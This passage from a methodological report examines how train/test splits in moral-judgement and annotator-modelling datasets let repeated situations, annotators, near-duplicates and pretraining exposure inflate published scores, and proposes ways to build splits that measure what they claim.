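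Tests on a third dataset gave mixed evidence of better generalisation. The F1 for hateful tweets rose from about 21 to 53 with Badjatiya and colleagues' method and from about 22 to 62 with Agrawal and Awekar's. But overall accuracy fell from 61% to 52% with the first method and from 60% to 56% with the second. The retrained models labelled far more tweets hateful, and labelling every tweet hateful would score an F1 of 59 on that dataset.

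### What a model learns about labellers

For labellers, the most useful evidence comes from TID-8, a collection of eight datasets that keep each person's labels. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, assembled it to test two ways of representing the person whose label a model has to predict:

- An *annotator embedding* is a list of numbers for each person, which training adjusts until it helps to predict that person's labels.
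- An *annotation embedding* starts with a list of numbers for each possible label and averages the lists for the labels that the person gave to other training examples. It therefore records how often the person uses each label.

The model gives each embedding a weight that depends on the text, and adds it to the representation from which it predicts the label.

Deng and colleagues tested these models on an "annotation split", in which the same people appear in training and test, and an annotator-disjoint "annotator split", in which no one appears in both. The next table gives accuracy for the five datasets with more than 50 labellers. "Usual label" is a lookup predictor that ignores the text and gives each person's most common training label. "With embeddings" is the best of three variants, which use either embedding alone or both together.

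| Task (labellers) | Usual label | Text only, known people | With embeddings, known people | Text only, new people | With embeddings, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (1,481) | 49.5 | 47.1 | 64.6 | 43.9 | 40.8 |
| Emotion (82) | 41.3 | 63.0 | 70.0 | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| Humour (1,059) | 45.7 | 54.3 | 58.2 | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| Speaker's certainty (496) | 25.6 | 40.8 | 44.4 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
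| Offensive tweets (819) | 61.7 | 75.1 | 76.7 | 74.9 | 74.2 |

Embeddings raise accuracy on every task for people seen in training, including by 17.5 points on sentiment, but the gain disappears on every task for new people. This is expected, because a new person's annotator embedding is as untrained as the author IDs were on Reddit, and there are no training labels from which to compute their annotation embedding.

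Deng and colleagues describe the loss on new people as minimal for four of the five datasets. This is true relative to the text-only model on the same split, but the best variant scores 8 points lower on emotion and nearly 5 points lower on humour for new people than for known people. On sentiment, the model with both embeddings falls from 64.6% to 37.9%, below the 42.6% from always predicting the overall most common label. The text-only model loses only three points on sentiment, so harder test data can explain little of the 27-point drop.

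The sentiment data is the clearest example in this report of the labeller mattering more than the text. Labellers chose one of five grades, from very negative to very positive. A labeller's usual grade alone predicted their labels at least as well as the text did. Its lead was 2.4 points, which is small for a test set of 1,419 labels.

Accuracy also depends on how the model is given the person's identity. When Deng and colleagues put the annotator's ID in front of the text, as Geva and colleagues had done with writers, accuracy fell on all five tasks, by as much as ten points on offensive tweets. This fits the earlier suspicion that the Reddit models lose little accuracy on new annotators because they learnt little about the annotators they were trained on.

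### Texts that repeat as well

In three of these five tasks (emotion, humour and speaker's certainty), texts almost certainly repeat across the training and test sets too. Deng and colleagues put 70% of each person's labels into the training set and 30% into the test set. The page that accompanies the data, *TID-8* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), mentions no rule that keeps all of a text's labels in the same set.

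The label counts for speaker's certainty support the view that each person's labels were split separately. The training set has 7,816 of the 11,545 labels, about 265 fewer than 70%. Rounding down the 70% share for each of the 496 people would lose about half a label per person, or roughly 250 in all. Assigning whole texts to one side of the split would have come much closer to 70%.

The humour task asks which of two short texts is funnier, and each pair has about five labels. If labels are split at random and each has a 30% chance of falling outside training, the probability that a test label shares its pair with at least one training label is 1 − 0.3⁴, or 99%. The annotator split also repeats texts, because the new people judge many of the same pairs. Neither split measures how well a model would predict a known person's reaction to a new pair, so the four-point gain from embeddings might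 be larger or smaller in that case.

### When repeated people matter more

Four conditions make repeated people a bigger problem than repeated situations, and they don't all apply to both roles.

The main risk factors for leakage through writers are a small number of writers and uneven workloads. One worker wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, and one user wrote 96% of the racist tweets in one tweet dataset. The most active annotator in the filtered Reddit corpus supplied at most 463 training verdicts, about 0.3% of the total, so learning any one annotator's habits adds little to a model's average accuracy.

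Repeated labellers can matter without either condition. The sentiment data has 1,481 labellers with similar workloads of about 41 labels each, and who the labeller is still matters more there than in any other TID-8 dataset. It's enough that labellers use the labels differently and that the model can identify them.

When there are few labellers, the result also depends on which of them end up in the test data. TID-8 includes a set of tweets about Brexit that six people, three of them Muslim immigrants to the UK, labelled for hate speech. Always answering "no hate" is right for 87% of the labels when all six people are in the test data, but for 95% when only the two people held out by the annotator split are. A text-only model trained on the other four scores 88% on those two, seven points worse than always answering "no hate". With a different pair held out, the model might have scored better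 than that rule.

The third condition is that people write free text, which can reveal much more about who they are than a choice between two labels. Removing the IDs from a dataset therefore solves the problem of repeated labellers, at least if everyone judges the same kinds of text, but not the problem of repeated writers.

The last condition is low agreement on each item, which in the additive model means a small situation variance, so memorising texts helps less. Two other comparisons within TID-8 illustrate it, because the annotation split for these datasets keeps whole texts together. It tests known people on new texts, while the annotator split tests new people on known texts:

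| Text-only model | Texts on which labellers disagree | New texts, known people | Known texts, new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect answers from the series *Friends* | 4 of about 5,600 | 61.8% | 84.6% |
| Offensive tweets | 5,800 of about 10,700 | 75.1% | 74.9% |

In the *Friends* data, three people judged whether a reply such as "I think that's great!" answers a yes-or-no question, and they almost never disagreed. A model trained on two people's labels and tested on the third's had therefore been trained on the correct answer to almost every test question. It scored 23 points higher than on new questions, and a predictor that repeated each question's training label would have scored almost 100%. This annotator-disjoint result doesn't show how well the model generalises to new questions.

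Labellers disagreed about more than half of the offensive tweets, and repeating the tweets gave no visible advantage. The two splits also differ in their training data, so the advantage may not have been zero, but it was clearly much smaller than in the *Friends* data.

Moral datasets can meet both sets of conditions at once. In Social-Chem-101, for example, paid workers wrote the rules of thumb, and other workers then labelled some of those rules. If the same worker wrote rules about many situations, that worker's style would still appear in both the training and test sets of a situation-disjoint split.

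## What published moral classification datasets did with their splits

What a published score measures depends on whether the researchers kept all the labels for each situation, or all the labels from each person, in a single split. Researchers who publish moral datasets don't always explain which they did.

The table below compares six cases. Two come from Scruples, which Lourie and colleagues built from the Reddit forum. Its Anecdotes are the forum posts, and its Dilemmas are 10,000 pairs of actions taken from those posts, such as hushing a toddler in a library and putting parsley on a roommate's eggs. Crowd workers chose the less ethical action in each pair. The third case is the corpus of Reddit conflicts that Welch and colleagues used to train an interpretation model.

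The other three don't use the forum. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) uses the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, in which annotators marked the moral values that tweets express. *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2023) presents NormLens, which was built by pairing photographs with actions and asking people whether each action would be wrong, acceptable or impossible in that setting. *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) contains German passages labelled by whether they use a moral value to support a demand.

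"Not stated" means that the researchers don't say in the main text of their paper. It isn't evidence of leakage.

| Dataset | Unit of the split | Same situation in two parts? | Same annotator in two parts? | Annotator IDs released? | What the main score covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scruples Anecdotes | Posts | No | Not stated | Not stated; verdicts come as totals | The forum's verdict on new posts |
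| Scruples Dilemmas | Pairs of actions, in the same part as their posts | No | Not stated | Not stated | Crowd workers' choice between new actions |
| Reddit conflicts, 2022 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Verdicts in new comments, possibly on familiar posts |
| Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, 2026 split | Tweets | No | Yes | Yes | Familiar annotators' labels on new tweets |
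| NormLens | None; all human judgements are test data | No human-labelled training data | No human-labelled training data | Not stated | Agreement with at least one annotator |
| Moralization Corpus | Five-sentence passages | Not stated for passages from one source | Not stated | Not stated | Prompted models' agreement with the final labels |

The comparison leaves out several well-known datasets: Social-Chem-101, the commonsense part of the ETHICS benchmark, the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus and the Moral Foundations Subjective Corpus. It therefore can't show how common each kind of split is across the field.

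### Scruples keeps each post whole

Lourie and colleagues put 27,766 posts in the training set, 2,500 in the validation set and 2,500 in the test set. They record a post's verdicts only as totals for each label, so one post's verdicts can't end up in different sets.

The scores are low. The models read the whole post and predict how its verdicts divide among five labels: the poster is wrong, the other person is wrong, everyone is, no one is, or the post needs more information. Lourie and colleagues also scored the models on the top label alone. The next table gives macro F1 on the test data for the better of two versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model.

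| | Anecdotes | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 16.1 | 34.2 |
| RoBERTa | 30.5 | 78.3 |
| People | 49.0 | 80.4 |
| Estimated ceiling | 70.7 | 84.6 |

The ceiling is the score of an imaginary *oracle* that is given, for every post, the probability that a random commenter would choose each label. The oracle still makes mistakes because the recorded top label comes from a limited number of verdicts, eight or fewer for half of the posts. Suppose 55% of the forum would side with the poster and 45% would side against them. After eight verdicts, the less popular side is ahead about 26% of the time and tied another 26%. Lourie and colleagues estimate the oracle's score by fitting a probability distribution to the vote counts of all the posts. In a simulation modelled on the Anecdotes, their estimate of macro F1 was off by 0.6%.

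The oracle is the lookup predictor described earlier, but with unlimited memory. Its score is therefore close to what a model with no moral understanding could reach if it had seen a great many other verdicts on every test post. RoBERTa scores 40 points lower, which gives an idea of how much a leak could add.

Lourie and colleagues suggest that the models struggle more with the stories than with basic moral judgements, since RoBERTa comes close to human performance on the short Dilemmas. Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues' post classifier also did poorly, as did the annotator models on new situations. These models are all small by current standards, but their results all indicate that the forum's verdicts are hard to predict without earlier verdicts on the same post.

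Splitting the Dilemmas took more care, because each one reuses actions from the Anecdotes. If Lourie and colleagues had split the two datasets separately, a model trained on the Anecdotes could have learnt the forum's verdict on an action and then been tested on the same action in the Dilemmas. They avoided this by pairing only actions whose posts were in the same split. Anyone who combines Scruples with Social-Chem-101 needs to take a similar precaution, because the two share many posts.

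Keeping posts whole still leaves open how much each post should count in training, since some posts in Scruples have thousands more verdicts than others. Lourie and colleagues' RoBERTa model had a macro F1 of 23.9 on the validation data when they trained it with every verdict as a separate example, and 34.6 when they gave every post equal weight. They suspect that heavily discussed posts dominated the training in the first case.

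The same imbalance affects accuracy figures that count verdicts, such as the 86% on a random split. Posts with the most test verdicts count most towards the score, and on a random split they also have the most training verdicts for a model to memorise. The baseline of always choosing the most common label also depends on whether verdicts or posts are counted. "The other person is wrong" makes up 54% of the verdicts in the Scruples validation data, but the score for always choosing it implies that it is the top label on about 70% of the posts.

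### What one label per situation leaves in place

Combining each situation's verdicts into one label removes only one kind of repetition. One person may have written several posts, perhaps about the same quarrel, and Lourie and colleagues don't say whether they kept each person's posts in the same split. Rules of thumb can also repeat, since two Social-Chem-101 workers could have written "You should keep your promises" for different situations, one in the training data and one in the test data. A model predicting whether people agree with the rule would then be tested on a rule it had already seen in training.

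Annotators also affect combined labels. In the additive model, the average verdict of *k* annotators on a situation includes the average of their annotator effects, which has variance σ²_A / *k*. With five annotators, a fifth of the annotator variance remains. If a new group labels each situation, that remainder is noise that no model can predict. But if one small panel labels everything, its strictness or leniency affects both the training and test labels. A model can learn this tendency, and its score then measures how well it imitates that panel.

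The Moralization Corpus shows how much labels can depend on who annotates. Five members of the team judged the same 150 test passages using the same detailed instructions. The two student assistants labelled 23% to 24% of the passages as moralizations, while the three more experienced annotators averaged 38%. In the final labels, which Becker and colleagues use as the standard, the figure is 49%, about twice the students' share.

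Becker and colleagues balanced their 11,503 passages by genre across the training, validation and test sets. The seven genres include parliamentary debates, court reports and non-fiction books. They don't say whether passages from the same book or debate could go into different sets. This matters little for their published scores, because they didn't train any models on the corpus. They gave five existing language models written instructions and compared the answers with the test labels. The best of the 35 combinations of model and instructions had a macro F1 of 77.6.

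They also refined the instructions through repeated evaluations but did not state which part of the data they used. Refining on the test passages would inflate the best score somewhat. Picking the best of 35 results on one test set also inflates it, though probably by only a point or two, since accuracy on about 1,700 passages has a standard error of roughly one point.

The split also matters to anyone who trains on this corpus, because moralizations make up 18% of the training data but 45% of the test data. Three experts rechecked the passages first labelled neutral, but only in the test data because the work took so long, and found another 278 moralizations. By my calculation from the published counts, that was nearly a quarter of the test passages labelled neutral before the recheck.

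If the training data has the same share of missed cases, about 1,450 of its 7,816 passages have labels that the experts would reverse. The 278 additions account for only about 16 points of the 27-point difference, so the two parts probably differed before the review. Becker and colleagues are re-annotating the full dataset before they train models on it.

### A test set without a training set

NormLens has about 2,000 situations with up to five judgements each, and Han and colleagues use all of them for testing. The training data contains no human judgements, so none can leak from training to test.

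The scoring rule is a bigger concern than the split. A model's answer counts as correct if at least one annotator gave it, so random guessing scores 33.3% on the 934 situations where the annotators were unanimous and 66.6% on the 1,049 where they gave two different answers. The best system tested, GPT-4 with machine-written descriptions of the photographs, scored 74.7% and 85.9% on the same two sets. The second figure is higher but much closer to the score from guessing.

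The majority baseline is also misleading. Han and colleagues average the models' scores over the three answers, so each answer counts equally, but they average the baseline of always answering "impossible" over situations, which gives 42.5%. The baseline would be 33.3% if it were averaged the same way as the models' scores.

Han and colleagues also fine-tuned several models on 90,000 examples that ChatGPT had written from image descriptions. The images came from the same three collections as the test photographs, and the team doesn't mention excluding those photographs. They sampled 30,000 descriptions, about 2% of the 1.4 million in the pool from which they drew the test photographs. Even with six descriptions per image, only about one test photograph in eight would recur in the training data, usually with a different action. This overlap can hardly explain why GPT-3 Davinci, the most improved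 model, rose from 36.6% to 58.0% on the unanimous situations.

A repeated writer is a more plausible concern, because ChatGPT wrote the actions in both the training examples and the test. But most of Davinci's gain came from cases where the correct answer was "impossible". It got none of these right before fine-tuning and 73.3% afterwards, while its score on acceptable actions fell from 97.4% to 69.7%.

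### Did the 87% come from new posts?

Welch and colleagues tested their interpretation model on two 70-20-10 splits, each balanced across a different grouping of the conflicts. Its accuracy was 87.0% and 87.2%. They don't say whether they split the data by post or by individual comment.

One detail suggests that they split the data by comment rather than by post. To study types of conflict, they took 500 posts from the test set, "corresponding to 1,653 comments", or 3.3 per post. The corpus has about 17 comments per post, so if the test set held whole posts, 500 typical ones would have come with around 8,700 comments.

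A random division of comments fits the smaller number better. With a tenth of the comments in the test set, a post with 17 comments would have 1.7 there on average, or 2.1 if posts with none there are left out. Posts on the forum differ greatly in how many comments they get, which pushes the average up further, so 3.3 is quite plausible. But this doesn't settle the question, because Welch and colleagues may have chosen posts with few comments or used only some of the comments on each post.

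The 87% accuracy doesn't show which unit Welch and colleagues split. In the later experiment by Plepi and colleagues, the text-only interpretation model scored 91.7% on a random split and 83.0% on new situations, and 87% is almost exactly halfway between them. The two teams also used different subsets of the verdicts. The code Welch and colleagues published should show which unit they split.

If the split kept all of a post's comments together, the 87% applies to comments on conflicts that were not in the training data. If it assigned comments individually, the model had trained on about 12 other verdicts on a typical test post, and the 87% applies to new comments in threads it had partly seen.

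Whether posts recur across the splits also affects how to interpret Welch and colleagues' findings about types of conflict. The model was right 86.1% of the time when the poster was in conflict with one person and 80.0% when there were several. They had expected this, reasoning that conflicts with more people are harder to follow. If posts recur, some of the difference could instead come from how many training verdicts the posts in each group had, or how well those verdicts agreed.

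### New tweets, familiar annotators

Ren and colleagues used a split that separates situations but not people. The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus has 35,108 tweets on seven topics, and 23 trained annotators labelled them. Each tweet has three to eight sets of labels, usually three or four. The labels follow Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into five pairs of virtues and vices, such as care and harm.

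Ren and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each virtue-vice pair to predict whether a given annotator will find the virtue, the vice or neither in a given tweet. They divided the tweets into five groups, keeping all the labels on a tweet together, and tested on each group in turn. If they had split the labels at random, nearly every test label would have been for a tweet that also had a label in the training set, even with so few labels per tweet.

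Their starting point is BERT, which turns a tweet into three scores, one for each answer. They then add an *annotator layer* that adjusts the result for the person who gave the label. The simpler version adds three numbers to the scores, and these numbers are different for each annotator:

adjusted scores for tweet *i* and annotator *j* = scores for tweet *i* + bias of annotator *j*

The smaller version uses only 69 numbers for all 23 annotators. The larger version gives each annotator separate weights on 256 features of the tweet, or 771 numbers per annotator, so it can represent someone who reacts strongly to some kinds of tweet and not to others. The table gives macro F1 for predicting individual labels, with the largest gains first.

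| Moral concern | BERT alone | With annotator biases | With annotator weights | Points gained with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56.3 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 16.6 |
| Authority | 57.3 | 64.6 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 64.3 | 70.0 | 7.9 |
| Care | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.1 | 7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.9 | 5.2 |
| Average | 62.6 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 10.2 |

Ren and colleagues describe the overall gain as a 10.2% improvement in accuracy, but it is 10.2 points of macro F1, a relative increase of 16%. The gain is over BERT trained without any information about the annotator, not over a model trained on combined labels. The BERT baseline gives the same answer for everyone who labelled a tweet, so whenever two annotators disagree, it is wrong about at least one of them.

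Ren and colleagues got a different result with combined labels. They trained BERT on a single label per tweet and compared it with the average of their model's predictions for all 23 annotators. The version of their model with biases did about as well as BERT, and the version with annotator weights did substantially worse. They point out that some groups of annotators have no tweets in common, so the average includes predictions for people who never labelled anything like the tweet being classified.

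Much of what the simpler version learns is how often each person uses each label. When Ren and colleagues replaced the learnt biases with numbers calculated from those frequencies, the model performed about as well. The frequencies may partly reflect which topics a person labelled, but topic can't fully explain them. Two annotators who had seen similar tweets leaned the same way on care but in opposite directions on fairness.

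The larger version gains most on authority and purity, where annotators agreed less than on care and fairness. The additive model predicts this, because knowing the annotator is more useful when annotators differ more. Purity and authority were also among the values that BERT predicted worst, so they had more room to improve.

None of these tests involves a new annotator, so Ren and colleagues have no figure for how well the model predicts labels from anyone outside the original 23. The layer has no biases or weights for someone who labelled nothing in the training data, and in the TID-8 experiments described earlier, similar information about annotators gave no benefit for new people. The average of 72.8 is a reasonable estimate of how well the model would predict these 23 annotators' labels on further tweets about the same seven topics.

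## Overlap that separate IDs do not remove: similar situations and pretraining data

A situation-disjoint split separates situations by ID, but one case can have several IDs. If someone asks the forum about a Spotify ban in March and posts an update in April, the two posts describe one quarrel but have different IDs, and the split may put one in the training data and the other in the test data. A large language model may also have been pretrained on the whole thread, including the verdicts, before any researcher split the dataset.

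### One case, several IDs

A repost or an update keeps the same people, most of the facts and usually the verdict. Paraphrases are harder to spot. Two crowd workers can describe the same quarrel in different words, and a dataset can contain both a forum post and a one-sentence summary of it.

Researchers also create variants on purpose. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva had a language model write 11 altered versions of each of 2,939 forum posts. If these versions were split at random, almost every post in the test set would have another version in the training set. Templates create the same problem. For *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) combined 594 statements about personal values with a set of question templates to make 16,000 examples, or about 27 per statement. A random split would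 put nearly every statement in both the training and test sets.

Situations can overlap more loosely by illustrating the same rule of thumb. A story about a dog off its leash and one about a cat in a neighbour's vegetable bed might both illustrate the rule that people should control their pets. This overlap matters only if the test is meant to cover new rules as well as new facts.

### Three hard splits in Moral Stories

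*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) has splits designed to separate similar cases as well as identical ones. The dataset contains 12,000 short stories by crowd workers. For each story, a worker chose one of three norms from Social-Chem-101 and wrote a situation, a person's intention, a moral and an immoral way to achieve it, and a consequence of each action. In one story, the norm is to keep pets on a leash, and James wants to tire out his border collie. He either walks her on the leash for an hour or lets her run loose.

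The classifier takes one of the two actions as input and predicts whether it is the moral one, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Emelin and colleagues divided the stories in three ways.

The norm-distance split tests the classifier on unfamiliar norms. The team embedded every norm and grouped the embeddings into 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, they measured the cosine distance from its centre to the nearest other centre. This distance is 0 when two embeddings point the same way and grows as they diverge. They used stories from the most isolated clusters for testing and validation, and the rest for training.

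The lexical-bias split tests whether the classifier relies on telltale words. The team listed 100 words that are especially common in either the moral or the immoral actions, then counted them in each story. Stories with the fewest went into the test data. Training stories contain 2.6 of these words on average, and test stories contain none.

The minimal-pairs split tests fine distinctions. It ranks stories by how many small edits, such as inserting or swapping letters, would turn one of a story's two actions into the other, and puts the stories that need the fewest edits in the test data.

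The table gives test accuracy in percent for RoBERTa, the 2019 language model that Lourie and colleagues also used. These scores are now mainly of historical interest.

| What the classifier reads | Isolated norms | No telltale words | Similar actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 84 | 79 | 80 |
| Action and norm | 92 | 88 | 87 |
| Action, norm, situation and intention | 93 | 92 | 90 |
| All of these and the consequence | 99 | 99 | 99 |

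The test on isolated norms was the easiest of the three, perhaps partly because the norms aren't very isolated. The average distance to the nearest cluster is 0.16 in the test data, compared with 0.05 in training, so most held-out norms probably still resemble a training norm fairly closely. Telltale words can also carry over from one norm to another. Emelin and colleagues give no score for a random split, so it is unclear how many points the clustering removed.

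Accuracy in the last row is high for a different reason. Workers tended to give moral actions good consequences and immoral actions bad ones, so the classifier can succeed by judging whether the outcome is pleasant. Accuracy stays at 98% to 99% even when the classifier sees only the action and its consequence. Holding out norms can't remove this pattern because it runs through the whole dataset. None of the three splits separates stories by worker, so one worker's stories can also appear in both the training and test data.

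### Finding near-duplicates

The simplest search looks for shared runs of words, called n-grams. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, describes a check that found test questions among training prompts by matching runs of eight words. An average forum post of 381 words has 374 such runs. Changing one word in the middle breaks eight of them and leaves 98% intact, so the method easily catches a lightly edited repost, but a retelling that changes every eighth word leaves no runs to match. Many titles are too short for eight-word runs to be much use, so a search of titles needs shorter runs.

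Embeddings can catch paraphrases, but their similarity is a poor guide to whether two situations are morally alike. "Banning my ex from my Spotify account" and "letting my ex stay on my Spotify account" would probably get similar embeddings, yet they describe opposite choices. The minimal-pairs split consists of such pairs, and a model that copied the label of the most similar training example could get them wrong.

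Researchers therefore need a similarity threshold above which two texts count as the same case, and they have to check it by hand. They can rank pairs by similarity, read a sample at several levels and find the level below which readers no longer recognise the same case. A threshold set too high misses paraphrases and leaves the score inflated, while one set too low removes cases that merely share a topic. Removing those cases leaves unusual situations in the test data, on which a model may do worse than on a typical new post.

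A loose threshold is especially harmful because there are so many pairs. The 21,000 posts in the Reddit corpus form about 220 million pairs, so a rule that wrongly links one pair in 10,000 would create 22,000 false links, more than one per post. If linked posts must stay on the same side of the split and the false links fell at random, chains of them would join about four fifths of the corpus into a single group. Real errors would cluster by topic, so the largest group would probably be smaller, but it could still be too big to split.

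Duplicates raise scores by widely varying amounts. Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, found training data leaking into the test data of several public language datasets and warned that such overlap raises the scores of models that memorise rather than generalise. In an extreme case described earlier, macro F1 fell by about 15 points when Arango and colleagues corrected for copied tweets.

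*GeneMask* (2023), a paper on DNA sequence models, reports the opposite result. Its team removed the test items that overlapped most with the training data and concluded that the overlap had contributed little to performance. The median overlap was at most 5.2% in all but one dataset, so there was little to memorise. No similar comparison seems to exist for the Reddit corpus, and its share of near-duplicate posts is unknown.

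Inexact copies of test examples can also raise scores. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, cites experiments in which training on masked or altered test examples raised scores almost as much as training on clean data from the same field. Removing only exact copies may therefore leave much of the increase.

### When the model has already read the thread

Large language models first learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the web, in a stage called *pretraining*. A model trained on a forum thread may be in the same position as the lookup predictor. However researchers split their own copy of the data, the split does not change what the model was pretrained on.

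Five studies from 2025 and 2026 had language models judge posts from the forum, and most tried to avoid threads that the models had read:

- Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, compared seven models with the forum.
- Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared the share of people who found an action acceptable with the share of a model's repeated answers that did.
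- Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models argue until they agreed on a verdict.
- Li, Kang and De Bie (2025), in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, compared five models with the forum's official verdicts.
- *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* measured how often altered posts changed a model's verdict.

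| Study | Posts | Precaution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sachdeva and van Nuenen, January 2025 | 10,826, October 2022 to March 2023 | Posts thought to postdate the training data | Best agreement with the forum 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect |
| Russo and colleagues | 1,618, July to December 2024 | Posts after the GPT models' cutoff, rewritten and filtered | GPT models' shares differ from people's by 23 to 25 points on average |
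| Sachdeva and van Nuenen, October 2025 | 1,000, January to March 2025 | Posts "likely excluded" from the training data | Pairs of models agree at once on 53% to 66% of posts |
| Li and colleagues | 847, 2018 to 2025 | None reported | 69% to 77% of verdicts match the forum's |
| *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* | 2,939, January to March 2025 | Recent posts, to reduce overlap | 12.4% of verdicts change when the post is altered |

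The figures measure different things, so they can't be ranked. The percentages for Li and colleagues combine their separate results for posts judged for and against the poster.

The most common precaution is to test a model on material published after its *knowledge cutoff*, but this protects less than it seems to. The cutoff usually refers to pretraining data. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), a paper about a physics competition, points out that developers can add later material in *post-training*, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. It concludes that a risk remains whenever the test was public before the model's release.

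By that standard, the sample that ends in March 2023 is not safe, because Google released Gemma 7B, one of the seven models, in February 2024. The researchers chose versions whose training data did not overlap with the posts, but they note that not all developers disclosed this. The 2025 samples are safer, since OpenAI released GPT-4.1 only about two weeks after the last post. Newer models, however, may have trained on posts from early 2025, and the verdicts could also enter their training data through published datasets.

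Russo and colleagues took the most elaborate precautions. They had GPT-4o-mini retell 22,451 posts without the forum's jargon, asked it three times whether each retelling seemed to come from the forum, and kept the 7.2% that it never identified. This filter tests whether the model recognises a type of text, which it can do even if its training data did not include the thread. The model might also retain the verdict on a post whose source it does not recognise. In addition, the filter leaves an unusual sample of posts.

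Rewriting causes a second problem, because the people judged the original post and the models judged the retelling. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment*, retelling a post from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts, while simply asking again changed about 8%. Those posts were probably absent from the training data, so memory can't easily explain the difference. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva warn that even careful rewrites can alter how responsible or distant a person seems. Part of the gap that Russo and colleagues found between people and models may therefore come from the retelling.

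A common test for memorisation is limited when applied to moral posts. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, researchers change the details of a known benchmark question and see whether the model still does well. Changing the numbers in a maths problem produces a new correct answer that anyone can check. A moral post has no such answer, so a changed verdict may be a reaction to the new wording rather than a sign that the model had memorised the original.

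### Having read a thread and scoring higher

The claim that a model has read a thread and the claim that reading it raised the model's score each need separate evidence. *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners* (2025) observes that many studies examine memorisation but few examine its effect on how well models solve problems.

One way to test the first claim is to hide an informative word in a text and ask the model to supply it. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar probe of three models, which found largely no evidence that they had memorised CommonsenseQA, one of the datasets in the earlier experiments on writers. A negative result is weak evidence that a text was absent from the training data, since a model may have learnt from the text without being able to reproduce it.

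Testing the second claim requires comparing models that differ only in their exposure to test items. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, made this comparison with maths and coding tests. They continued pretraining small language models on 25 billion tokens, mixing five copies of each test item into the first 2 billion for some models and none for others. The copies raised scores at first, but the advantage faded and could be close to zero by the end, so a model trained on a test item may gain almost nothing from it.

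That result may not carry over to the forum, because a verdict is a single label, which is easier to memorise than the worked solution a maths problem requires. The most popular threads also reappear on other sites, so they may occur throughout a model's training data.

The study by Li and colleagues used top-rated posts from as far back as 2018, which models are very likely to have read. It excluded contested posts, and each remaining post had an official verdict. A model that reliably recalled those verdicts would score close to 100%, but the best two reached about 77%. The models' majority vote cleared the poster in 36% of the cases where the forum had blamed the poster, and blamed the poster in 10% of the other cases. Exposure to these threads evidently didn't give the models dependable recall. It might still have raised their scores by several points, but the study has no unexposed posts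 or models for comparison.

The results of Russo and colleagues also show no sign that the models remembered verdicts. Their dilemmas are spread evenly from near-even splits to near-unanimity, so a rule that always predicted an even split would miss by about 25 points on average. The GPT models missed by 23 to 25. But this is little evidence about whether the models would recall verdicts on the original posts, since the precautions were meant to prevent recall.

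Some experiments are less vulnerable to the problem because they compare two versions of the same model. Nie and colleagues used forum posts to test whether fine-tuning had shifted a model's values, with labels from GPT-4o in place of the forum's verdicts. Both versions had the same pretraining, so they started with the same memorized threads, though memorization could still affect the size of the shift.

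### What a comparison by date can show

A *temporal split* trains on older posts and tests on newer ones. For a pretrained model, researchers can instead compare its scores on posts from before and after its training cutoff. *ReasoningWeekly* (2025) does this with puzzles from a weekly radio programme and finds no significant difference (p = 0.129). The reported test statistic fits a comparison of nine pairs of scores, presumably one pair per model, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

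A difference between the two periods wouldn't prove exposure either, because the forum changes. New topics appear, regular commenters leave, and people may become stricter or more forgiving about the same behaviour. A model can do worse on later posts because they are harder or because commenters now judge them differently. *SoK* (2024), a review of methods for detecting training data, describes a similar error. A detector tested on old and new texts may seem to identify a model's training data when it is only telling the periods apart by their language.

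The balance of verdicts is only a partial check. Russo and colleagues report 63% NTA and 27% YTA for late 2024, a 70 to 30 split between the two labels, which is about the same as in the older Reddit corpus. The match is uncertain because those shares add up to 90%, while the paper gives 98.6% for both labels together. The balance could also stay the same even if the kinds of conduct people condemn changed greatly.

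A second model with an earlier cutoff can help separate the effect of exposure from that of changes in the forum. Suppose a model scores 77% on posts from before its cutoff and 72% on later ones, while an older model, released before any of these posts appeared, scores 70% and 67%. The older model can't have been trained on either set, so its three-point fall suggests that the later posts are harder. Exposure might then explain about two points of the newer model's five-point fall. This estimate assumes that changes in the forum affect both models equally, which may not hold if the newer model has learnt more about recent topics and attitudes.

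## How to build a split that measures what is claimed

A test score predicts how well a model will do in use only if the test verdicts relate to the training data in the same way as the verdicts the model will predict in use. Choosing a split therefore starts with deciding which of the four test conditions described earlier matches that use. A model that predicts the next reply in a busy forum thread has other verdicts on the post and often the commenter's past verdicts, while an advice service for the general public usually has neither. A good score in one condition is weak evidence about the others. For example, *A Comparative Study of Pairwise Learning Methods based on Kernel Ridge Regression* (2018) notes that a recommender system that works well for new users might do poorly on new items.

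### A dispute over repeated people

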